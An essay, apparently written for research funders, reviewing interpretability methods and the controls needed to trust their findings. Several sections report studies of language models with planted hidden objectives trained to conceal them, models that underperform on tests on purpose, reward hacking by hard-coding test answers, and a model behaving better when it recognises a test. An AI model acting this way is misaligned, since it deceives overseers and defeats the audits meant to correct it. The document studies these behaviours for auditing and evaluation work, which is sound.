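A direction can pass this control. The team ran the same search on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and found a direction that did. Patching along it cut the score by 140.7%, enough to make the model prefer the wrong name on average. After the team removed the disconnected part, patching still cut the score by 127.5%.

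According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), defenders of the search method replied that its explanations still let people predict and control what the model does. That is a fair reply if a grantee promised control, but not if the grantee claimed that the model stores the order of the names in that layer. The distinction also matters for editing facts in a model. Researchers had used a form of patching to locate facts such as the Eiffel Tower's city, and then changed them by editing the weights there. Later work found that edits can succeed in places where the fact supposedly is not stored, so a successful edit doesn't prove the location. Makelov and colleagues suggest that these edits create a dormant pathway too.

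Even without a dormant pathway, the score can depend on how the ablation is done. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of GPT-2's performance on the indirect-object task. Miller and colleagues varied whether they ablated heads or connections, used average or resampled activations, and distinguished between word positions. Depending on these choices, scores for the same circuit could exceed 100% or fall below 0%. The ablation closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis gave a median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit separated the two names more sharply than the full model did.

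The result also depends on whether the scores are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit scores 3 and 2. Wang and colleagues' method averages the scores first and gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also got much higher figures on the real data when they took percentages first. Some single sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent, so an average of 87% gives little information about how well the circuit matches the model on any given sentence.

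The researchers do not think that any one setting is correct. In tiny transformers compiled from known programs, they examined a connection that carried only the positions of words. Setting it to zero destroys that information, but resampling leaves it intact, because positions are the same in every input. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit therefore depends on whether "the task" includes working out positions. When the reference circuit and the search used the same kind of ablation, all three automated methods they tried recovered the circuit perfectly. I find this encouraging for the method, but it also suggests that a score is hard to interpret without its settings.

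### Many explanations for one network

Mahale's circuit-finding tools often produced different circuits for the same task in GPT-2. Because the tools could be at fault, Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to list every possible circuit. They trained one, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They also found an average of about 536 ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates that fit the activations, or 45,543 in all.

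The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. Statisticians call this kind of problem non-identifiable, meaning that several answers fit equally well and more data of the same kind cannot separate them. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the matches to one either.

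The problem worsened in larger networks, where the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 with two units per layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which offers some hope for language models, since they must use the same units for many tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

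These counts somewhat overstate the problem. Apart from added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to expose a wrong explanation. The team also counts the same algorithm in two parts of the network as two incompatible explanations. In a network with redundancy, such as GPT-2 with its backup heads, more than one circuit can do the task alone. It is a mistake to call any one of them "the circuit", or to predict from it what will happen when someone disables it.

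### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results from networks with random weights, which have no learned mechanism to find.

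One of its experiments used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property off a model's activations, to test the claim that BERT's layers represent whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, which researchers would once have accepted as sufficient evidence. The control was the same probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. None of the trained model's layers was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. A random network still preserves information about the words in a review, so a probe can learn that "terrible" suggests a negative one.

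The test is simple:

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If none of 20 random copies matches the real model, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the customary 0.05. A high *p* does not prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, and its advantage over the random copies did grow in the later layers. When the probes tested for parts of speech instead, the middle layers clearly outperformed the random copies. Some findings therefore survive the control, but their effects are much smaller than a comparison with guessing suggests.

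Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) reports that Heap and colleagues trained them on random transformers and got automated interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. These scores measure how well a written label predicts when a feature will be active. Readable features are therefore weak evidence that the model learned the concepts in their labels. Separately, simple baselines often beat these features in practical use. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Sutter and colleagues showed that even methods based on causal abstraction can fit explanations to random networks.

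### Paraphrases and certified bounds

Ladner and Althoff tested whether the features found by sparse autoencoders and transcoders survive small changes of wording. Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders but are trained to reproduce what an MLP layer does. People study both in place of the model itself, and researchers usually check them by how well they reconstruct the model's activations on ordinary text. In one example, the top features for a sentence concern culture in the sense of growing a pathogen. After a synonym swap, the top features concern workplace culture, and an auditor relying on them would let a dangerous request through.

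The paper compared the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase, in small models from five open families. When a single word changed, an average of about 11 to 18 of the 20 features stayed the same, depending on the model and the type of stand-in. When another model rewrote the whole sentence, the average ranged from about 5 to 14. (These counts are converted from the paper's overlap index.) The paper also reports drops of 73% and 95%, but only for the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, the least stable of the nine stand-ins.

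An explanation whose features change under a paraphrase may still be right, since the model itself may be computing something different. Ladner and Althoff found that the underlying model changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-word paraphrases. Stable features don't guarantee a correct explanation, because a stand-in that always produced the same harmless features would have perfect overlap but give an auditor no information about the model.

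They therefore propose a second test, which asks whether the stand-in matches the model. It starts from a region of activations that contains those produced by the paraphrases. A verification program then tries to prove that, everywhere in the region,

|layer's value − stand-in's value| ≤ *δ*

for every number in the output. An autoencoder has to match the activations it was given, and a transcoder has to match the MLP's output. Attacks that look for bad cases show how large *δ* must be at least, and the proof shows how large it can be at most. For GPT-2, both limits grew in later layers, to a level that Ladner and Althoff think may rule out meaningful interpretation. Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder with the bound in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90%. Still, the proof could guarantee that only two or three of the top 20 features would stay active.

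A bound like this covers infinitely many inputs that nobody has tried. So far it covers only one layer at a time, because the proven regions are still too small to chain together across a whole model. It also limits only the numerical difference between the stand-in and the model. A stand-in could match the model almost perfectly and still have mislabeled features, or have no feature for what an auditor was looking for.

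### Descriptions in plain English

Researchers at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders in 2026. One copy of a model turns an activation into a short English description, and another copy turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 0.6 to 0.8 of the variation in the activations, on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect.

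Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this score does not test whether the description is true. Suppose the description is "This state fires on words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news." The first claim may be enough to recover the activation. If so, the second could be false or missing without much effect on the score.

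The Anthropic researchers had already tested part of this by deleting individual statements from descriptions and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true statements hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false statements that were near the topic hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld see this as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the topic, and that truth helps only because true statements tend to be close. All these statements were about the text the model was reading, not what the model was doing with it. The rate of invented details stayed flat during training.

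One experiment by the Anthropic researchers is a good reply to part of the charge. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme and used the difference to intervene on the model, which then ended its line with "mouse" about half the time. So the descriptions can identify states that affect the output. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the evidence came from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. Anthropic's team also treats the descriptions as hypotheses and checks them by other means, so the disagreement is smaller than the paper's title suggests.

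The objection has more force for hidden goals and evaluation awareness, where independent checks are scarce. When the Anthropic researchers made test prompts more realistic, the descriptions mentioned testing less, as we would expect if they were accurate. But the same thing would happen if the internal state being described only tracked how artificial a prompt looks. Šekrst and Geld show that false descriptions can score well, but not how often they do, because they ran no experiments of their own.

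### How long correction took

Defenders of interpretability can reply that the field found these errors itself. Apart from the argument about English descriptions, researchers exposed them through further experiments on existing models or purpose-built networks, without waiting for a more capable system. How much this helps a funder depends on how long the errors take to find.

| Claim or practice | In use by | Correction | Approximate delay |
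|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation shows what an image model relies on | 2014 | Adebayo and colleagues, October 2018 | 4 years |
| Top inputs reveal what a neuron in a language model means | 2019 | Bolukbasi and colleagues, April 2021 | 2 years |
| A circuit that passes the tests is "the" circuit | 2021 | Méloux and colleagues, February 2025 | 4 years |
| 26 heads keep 87% of GPT-2's performance on one task | November 2022 | Miller and colleagues, July 2024 | 20 months |
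| A direction found by search is where the model stores a variable | March 2023 | Makelov and colleagues, November 2023 | 8 months |
| Readable autoencoder features reflect what a model learned | 2023 | Heap and colleagues, 2025 | 2 years |

The median delay is about two years. A funder who decided on a grant renewal after one year would have done so before the correction in five of the six cases. The table probably understates the problem, because it can only include errors that somebody caught. To estimate how many remain, a funder could pay a team to rerun a random sample of published findings with better controls.

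Some of these mistakes would have been more serious than others. Someone who believed the 87% in 2023 would have been wrong about its precision, but right that those heads matter to the task. Someone who paid in 2016 for a tool to debug image classifiers with guided backpropagation might have bought something close to an edge detector. By then the method had begun to spread, and Adebayo and colleagues mention its use in software for finding shadows in ultrasound images. In these examples the local claim held up better than the tool claim, but funders more often want to pay for tool claims.

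Researchers are also slow to apply corrections from one method to another. By 2018 they were comparing probes with random networks, and that year the same idea exposed the problem with the saliency maps. Sparse autoencoders for language models became popular in 2023, but Heap and colleagues' test came about two years later. Researchers apply corrections more readily within a single line of work. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) cites the BERT result and uses prompts from at least two kinds of text for each neuron it studies. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the 2018 weight test on its own saliency maps, which do change when the weights are randomized. It concludes that the maps show what the model really sees, but the test only establishes that they depend on the weights.

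Being able to run a decisive experiment is less useful to a funder if nobody runs it until after the money is spent. Funders can fix this by paying for the control experiment along with the original study.

### Controls to ask for

Many of these controls are cheap. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several need only a single run of the model or less, and it exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. When a grantee presents something as a finding, a funder can ask for whichever of these apply:

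- **Random weights.** Run the whole analysis on at least 20 copies of the network with random weights, and report how many score as well as the real one.
- **Other data and directions.** Check a feature's label on a different kind of text, and see whether random directions get equally convincing labels.
- **The whole component.** If patching one direction works, patch the entire component too, then repeat the patch without the part that cannot affect the output.
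- **Other ablations.** Report the score under several reasonable settings, with its spread across individual inputs.
- **Rival explanations.** Search for a different explanation that passes the same tests, and report any that turn up.
- **Paraphrases.** Reword the inputs, and report whether the model's own answer changed along with the features.
- **Predictions from descriptions.** If a tool describes an activation in words, use the description to predict what an intervention will do, and test the prediction on the original model.

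## Testing whether interpretability tools find what matters

Researchers have tested interpretability tools on models with planted answers and against simpler methods. In both kinds of test, the tools have mostly done worse than their supporters hoped.

### Networks with a known answer

The surest way to know what a network computes is to write the program it runs. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer (the type of network behind chatbots), so anyone can check a tool's output against the program. But compiled weights look very different from trained ones, and a tool that works on them may fail on a real model. InterpBench, from 2024, is more realistic because it trains small transformers to carry out a chosen circuit. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, from 2025, mostly scores methods on ordinary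 language models. In its test of how well methods locate a given variable inside a model, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than raw activations.

Researchers can plant features as well as programs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a synthetic set-up in which the experimenters knew every true feature. Three of the four leading autoencoder designs they tried recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, but would have looked respectable on the usual reconstruction test because their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation.

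In most of these tests, the experimenter specifies which task or variable the tool should look for. An auditor of a new model has a harder job, because she doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it or what the problem might be.

### An audit with a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what it was. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores from the system that grades a model's answers without doing what the graders wanted. The researchers planted it with the help of documents describing the behaviour, then trained the model to conceal it. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

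This was a success for auditing, but it is weaker evidence for any particular tool. The audit introduced a way to question the model without access to its internals, in which the auditor has it write the user's side of a conversation, where it may reveal things it has learned to hide in its own replies. Another method was to drop the chat format and have the model continue raw text. In the experiments, semantic search, which looks up training documents by their meaning, was also a good baseline for the sparse autoencoder, so someone who could read the training data had an easier way to get much of the same information.

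One model and four teams are also too few to rank tools, and nobody can rerun the game with the same people, because they already know the answer. Bricken and colleagues later replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start each run without knowing the answer. In a separate 2025 audit by Taylor and colleagues, some models deliberately underperformed on tests, and auditors who could only question the models could not tell which ones. Questioning alone was therefore not enough to detect at least one kind of fault.

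### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger version of the game. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours. One copy might praise everything an Anthropic researcher shows it while treating other people normally, and another might quietly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, training some copies on conversations that showed it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. At first the models often confessed when asked, so the team trained them not to. The milder method used only examples of answers that hid the behaviour, and the stricter one also penalised confessions. The team made one model for each combination of behaviour, planting method and confession training, for a total of 56.

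An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the auditor. It could chat with the model being audited and use one additional tool, and then it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess matched, which is a generous standard. The team ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
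|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text continuation, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| The user's side of the conversation, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Control of the first words of each reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The first three tools work entirely from outside the model. Without the helper, they scored 34.5 to 35.0%, no better than ordinary chat, mainly because the agent used them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation, the agent never tried it.

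The benchmark also had five internal tools, which helped most on the easiest models, those that had learned from documents and had the milder silencing. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter silencing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which turns activations from a middle layer into the words they would predict, gave little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, did better. Honesty steering, which pushes activations in a direction associated with honest answers, made models report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them.

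On this benchmark, questioning the model worked better than looking inside it. The best tool, raw text continuation, came close to reading the training data, because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar text when it continues a document. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with milder silencing. It had much less to recover from models trained on conversations. When those models also had the stricter silencing, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

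The comparison was not quite even, because the helper wrote fresh prompts and could take hints from the agent, while the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle read activations from a fixed set of 50 generic prompts. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from how the team packaged the tools. The agent also sometimes missed evidence that a tool had surfaced. On a model that cheats at impossible coding problems by hard-coding the test answers, the sparse autoencoder surfaced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and expect it may narrow as agents improve. The auditor, Haiku 4.5, was a small model even when they ran the study, so somebody should rerun the benchmark with a stronger one before dismissing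 the internal tools.

Sparse autoencoders did best on a document-trained model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. This probably overstates how much the autoencoder helps, because the model was one of the 12 on which the team had tuned its tools. The agent found the same behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two outside tools.

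### How the planting affects the result

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Julian Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that training a model on one narrow subject leaves easily read traces in its activations, even when the model processes unrelated text. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their own models easier to audit than a model whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely.

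Planting a behaviour can also make the job harder, so funders can't always treat a tool's score as an upper limit. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows this with 80 small models from the earlier Pando suite, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. (A model organism is a model with a planted behaviour, named by analogy with the fruit flies and mice of biology.) The original developers had trained the models to give a one-word answer, and when Wang, Bau and Wallace asked one of them to explain its decision, it gave no reasons, which leaves little for an auditor who relies on questions. The original training had also damaged the models in ways that affected internal tools. After the researchers retrained all 80 with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most at recovering the rule on the models that had regained most of their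 general ability.

In a second suite, of 19 models with harmless quirks, the logit lens again did better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge. The rank correlation was 0.76, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly. These are correlations, and the researchers do not claim the damage caused the failures.

They then built their own test, meant to resemble a fault that a medical model might pick up by accident. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to lean towards a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, towards aggressive treatment when the patient is young, or towards a low dose when the patient is Asian. To limit the damage, they mixed the trained weights with the original ones:

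new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trained weights

The model is fully trained at *q* = 1, and the bias is gone at *q* = 0. In the paper's most detailed example, the bias was as strong at *q* = 0.8 as at 1, and it fell below the paper's threshold only at 0.6 and lower. As *q* fell, the model's medical accuracy and style of reasoning moved back towards the original. An experimenter can therefore undo some of the damage with almost no loss of the planted behaviour.

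They audited 163 of these models, giving an AI auditor the model's answers and, in some runs, an internal tool. All three internal tools helped the auditor find the racial bias, but steering lowered its score on the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Questions alone worked well when the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. The link between realism and detection also changed direction from one bias to another. An internal tool revealed more about models with the racial bias when they kept more medical accuracy, but less about models with the gender bias when they kept more chat ability. Funders therefore can't correct for planted behaviour being artificial by subtracting a fixed amount from a tool's score.

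Wang, Bau and Wallace also list what 11 earlier projects measured. All of them checked that the planted behaviour was present, but none fully measured whether the model could still hold a normal conversation. The list includes only the first check for *AuditBench*, although that paper's appendix also covers damage to instruction-following. A funder who pays for an audit benchmark can ask for both measurements.

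### Comparison with simpler methods

The other way to test a tool is to pick a task people already want done and see whether the tool beats the usual method. No one has to plant anything, and the result bears directly on whether the tool is worth funding. Most of these comparisons have involved sparse autoencoders because the field had invested heavily in them.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested two jobs: detecting a concept in text and steering, which here means changing activations so that the model's reply brings in a chosen concept. In the steering test, the model receives an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a poem, and has to work in a concept such as baseball. Another model rates the reply 0, 1 or 2 for following the instruction, for including the concept and for fluency. The three ratings then combine as

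score = 3 / (1/instruction + 1/concept + 1/fluency)

A fluent reply that follows the instruction but includes baseball awkwardly might get ratings of 2, 1 and 2, for a score of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three ratings makes the score zero, so a steered model gets no credit for writing about baseball if it doesn't write the poem. Sparse autoencoders did poorly at both tasks. The best steering method, by a wide margin, was to ask the model in the prompt to include the concept.

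That comparison is fair when the goal is to produce a particular text, such as a poem about baseball. It is a less fair test of whether the features are real, because developers train chatbots to follow written instructions but not to respond well when someone overwrites their activations.

In the same year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test more relevant to safety: detecting whether a user's request is harmful, even when the user adds a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to get the model to comply. They chose this task partly because they expected sparse autoencoders to do well at it. A simple probe can rely on accidental patterns in its training examples. They expected a probe built from a few meaningful features to avoid this, and so to work better on jailbreaks that weren't in its training data.

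The team trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, which included new jailbreaks and innocent requests that looked harmful (such as asking to put a dangerous sentence into capital letters). A probe's score was the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations scored 0.999 on the new data. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe with around 20 features fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but it did worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks, where the team had predicted it would do better.

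Another result suggests why. When the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves, the probe's score on the new data fell by 0.048 because the autoencoder had lost some of the information the probe needed. More training on chat data reduced the drop only to 0.039.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the sparse autoencoder, because inspecting its features revealed a flaw in the data, and fixing that flaw helped the linear probe just as much. The researchers noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests was responding to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also uncover accidental patterns of this kind.

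The DeepMind team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders because of this and similar findings elsewhere, but it did not conclude that looking inside models is useless. A linear probe also reads activations, and the team was surprised by how well it worked for a method that takes so little compute. But a probe cannot find a problem that nobody thought to label, since somebody has to supply the examples of harm. The best remaining argument for sparse autoencoders is that they might find something unexpected, as they did with the question marks.

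### Later results

Other comparisons from the same period had mostly similar results. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, also found that linear probes beat autoencoder probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic found a slight advantage for autoencoders at spotting requests related to biological misuse, where the evidence may be spread across a long prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues obtained similar gains on multi-word inputs with a better ordinary probe.

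Kantamneni and Engels had wanted the autoencoders to outperform the baselines. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they write that they "were initially tricked by promising results", and that the improvements disappeared each time they tried hard to find a strong baseline. Their account is useful to anyone reading a favourable comparison, because a less patient team with the same hopes would have published the first result.

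Interpretability tools have had some successes. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes Sieve, a set of autoencoders trained on code, which improved a model's performance on problems involving regular expressions (a notation for matching patterns in text). Smith and colleagues regard such cases as somewhat niche, because "is a regular expression" is a simple concept that an autoencoder can easily capture.

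The most direct challenge to *AxBench* came in May 2026. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the features were better than their labels, which came from a language model that guessed what each feature meant. They used posts from Stack Exchange, where users tag their own questions, and looked for features that were active on posts with one tag but not on the rest. They kept the 50 best matches for each forum. They also chose the intervention strength separately for each feature, whereas *AxBench* had used one strength for all of them.

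On several forums, steering with these features matched the *AxBench* score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses little compute because it trains only a small addition to the weights. Prompting still scored higher. The paper's full title says that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, which is a stronger claim. The LoRA score came from the original set of concepts, while the features were tested on new ones. The new concepts were probably easier, since prompting scored higher on them than on the originals, and LoRA might have too if it had been tested on them.

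Their procedure also selected the features on which it was then tested. The results are therefore good evidence that some features control what their labels describe, but much weaker evidence that an engineer who needs a particular concept will find a feature for it. The procedure also needs labelled data, which sparse autoencoders were supposed to do without. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, and see more use for it in research than in products.

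### Internal evidence in release decisions

Developers have also begun to use these tools on models they are about to release, where nobody has planted anything to find and the right answer is unknown. In the best-documented case, from September 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (the developer's published report on the model's testing) describes an investigation into evaluation awareness. During training, the model behaved increasingly well on honeypots, which are test scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, while a feature that the researchers labelled "fake or suspicious content" became more active on those tests. This raised the possibility that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

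When the researchers suppressed this feature and others like it and ran the tests again, the model misbehaved more often. In one scenario, it had to train a content filter and had access to user data marked "do not use". Normally it refused to use the data, but with the feature suppressed, it used the data and wrote that it was violating the policy. In another scenario, about a mine that was poisoning villages downstream, the unaltered model identified the situation as a test and declined to continue, while the altered one kept production going.

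Suppressing a feature shows what it can do, but not how much it matters in a normal run. To measure that, the researchers sampled ten responses from an earlier version of the model to each of 100 honeypots and checked whether the features predicted which responses would be bad. The features were only weakly predictive. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained only part of the improvement in test behaviour. It added that the effect need not involve deception, since noticing a test might remind a model of its principles.

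Anthropic released the model. The decision was supported by the finding that, even with the features suppressed, it misbehaved no more often than two of the company's earlier models. But the investigation made the ordinary test scores weaker evidence, because some of the good behaviour depended on the tests looking like tests. The card calls for more realistic tests and recommends that internal audits become standard before release. It also says that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests would probably not give enough confidence about its behaviour in the real world.

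Anthropic intervened on the model it was about to release, so the features had to work only in that model, and the evidence did not require showing that the tool works in general. This may be the most practical use of interpretability so far. Any conclusion about the model's safety in real use still goes beyond those tests, and the intervention could not check it.

In April 2026 Anthropic went further in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods, lists autoencoder features including "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic restricted the model to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, but it gave the large increase in the model's capabilities as the reason, so the decision is not evidence that the interpretability tools changed the outcome. Anthropic used similar checks soon afterwards in its assessment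 of Claude Opus 4.7. These checks had become routine at one developer, but the company did not credit them with holding back a model in either of the two cases described here.

### How far a tool claim can be checked

Anyone with the weights can rerun the version-number researcher's experiment in an afternoon. *AuditBench* ran 11,648 investigations for its main comparison (56 models, 13 set-ups and 16 runs of each combination), and the answer still depended on how the team had trained the models and which agent did the auditing. Claims about tools can therefore be checked on models that exist today, but each check takes far more work and gives a less conclusive answer.

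Comparisons between methods also go out of date. A claim that one method beats all the alternatives can become false as soon as somebody writes a better prompt or trains a better probe, whereas a correct claim about GPT-2 small's attention heads stays correct because the model will never change. A comparison can also become true again, which is roughly what Jørgensen and Hansen argue happened with sparse autoencoders 16 months after *AxBench*.

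A tool can also fail even though the finding behind it holds on the original data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gives the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish using the masculine form. Suppose that in the available data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and a researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine translation. Her intervention works every time, but she still can't tell whether the neuron responds to the profession, which would be a bias, or to the person's sex, which would be harmless. If she uses it as a bias detector, it may flag any sentence about a man. She can find out only by testing sentences that differ from her original data, such as ones about female doctors or men with other jobs.

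The paper argues that interpretability could help developers fix known faults, detect hidden ones and predict new ones, if its claims met the standards of falsifiability, predictability and reproducibility. It rates sparse autoencoders "maybe" on the first two and "no" on reproducibility, because the features they find depend on the data used to train them. In one case, researchers using chat data found a feature for refusing harmful requests, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model. The paper rates probes higher on reproducibility and "maybe" on the other two standards.

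A funder paying for a tool can set aside part of the grant for a second team to try to beat the tool with prompts, probes and a search of the training data. The same team could prepare the test models and keep the planted faults secret until the first team has submitted its answers.

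## Judging whether the field as a whole has progressed

In the 2023 podcast, Yudkowsky also made the stronger claim that people can tell whether interpretability has progressed. Experiments on single findings do not settle this, because somebody has to decide how much each finding matters. The people who have tried since 2023 have reached very different verdicts.

### Yudkowsky's own yardstick

Yudkowsky put his test on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. His market, *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful …*, resolves to "yes" if anyone finds a pattern inside a language model whose meaning was unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006, an arbitrary date he chose from before the rise of deep learning. He intends the market to express a prediction that nobody will manage it, because researchers will only decode steps that older programs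 could already perform. For example, he expects that they will not have explained how a model talks like a person.

The market's description starts with a study that claimed to find where the model GPT-J stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France, and changed it so that the model placed the tower in Rome. Yudkowsky gives this no credit, because the pioneers of AI could have written the same fact as in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome). GPT-J could also give directions from Berlin to the relocated tower, but the study did not explain how. He also excludes map coordinates, which video games used long before 2006, although he says finding them inside a language model would be a mighty triumph. Nor does he count standard statistical methods such as linear regression, or learning algorithms that neuroscientists already knew.

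Researchers can therefore explain a mechanism perfectly and still make no progress by this standard. The GPT-2 circuit finds the names, rules out the repeated one and outputs the other, a procedure that a programmer could have written in 2006. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) describes a circuit that finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by going from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, which amounts to two table lookups. A better candidate might be the "global workspace" that Anthropic reported in 2026, which holds thoughts inside Claude that do not appear in its output. But the name comes from a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars published in the 1980s, so Yudkowsky would presumably ask what Claude's workspace does that the theory did not describe.

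Yudkowsky says openly that he resolves the market by his personal judgement. Somebody has to decide what counts as unfamiliar, but relying on his judgement makes the price hard to interpret. A copy of the page stored in May 2026 showed 26%. One trader might think there is a 50% chance of a finding that deserves a "yes" and a 50% chance that Yudkowsky would accept it, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Another might trust him completely and put the chance of such a finding at 25%. Both would pay the same price, although the first thinks such a finding is twice as likely as the second does.

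Other judges could easily differ from him. Sripada (2026), in *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, argues that until recently cognitive science had very little to say about how open-ended language use or creativity works, and that language models are changing this. Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026), in *Reify This*, argue that interpretability rests on the mistake of treating abstractions and statistical artefacts as concrete things. A judge persuaded by *Reify This* might reject every candidate that a judge persuaded by Sripada put forward.

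### How far there is to go

The website of *If Anyone Builds It* applies a different standard, which a finding can meet without counting towards the market. It describes the Transluce demonstration, in which researchers recorded what kinds of text most strongly activated each position in a small Llama model and trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When the Llama model said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9, they looked up the most active positions and found summaries about the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. They suppressed the positions for dates and verses, and the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded hard because he had never before seen anybody debug a language model's thought directly. However, cognitive scientists already knew about misleading associations in 2006, so the demonstration would not have won his market.

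Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the field has covered between 1/5,000th and 1/50th of the distance to being able to deal with AI's major problems. Their standard for understanding is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Its engineers could have explained the entire meaning of every number in it and predicted what changing one would do. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate, without having calculated the figure, that all interpretability work so far has achieved less than a thousandth of that understanding.

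The range matters for planning. If understanding doubled every year, a field 1/50th of the way to its goal would reach it in about six years, and one 1/5,000th of the way would take about twelve. But nobody has a unit for measuring understanding, and each new generation of models is much more complex than the last, so the field can learn more every year and still end up further from its goal.

None of this contradicts the site's claim that a grantmaker can tell good research from bad more easily in interpretability than in Yudkowsky and Soares's own line of work, because that claim is about individual projects. A funder could accept it, pay only for sound projects, and still end up with a field that had barely started.

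### Finding most of a model's problems

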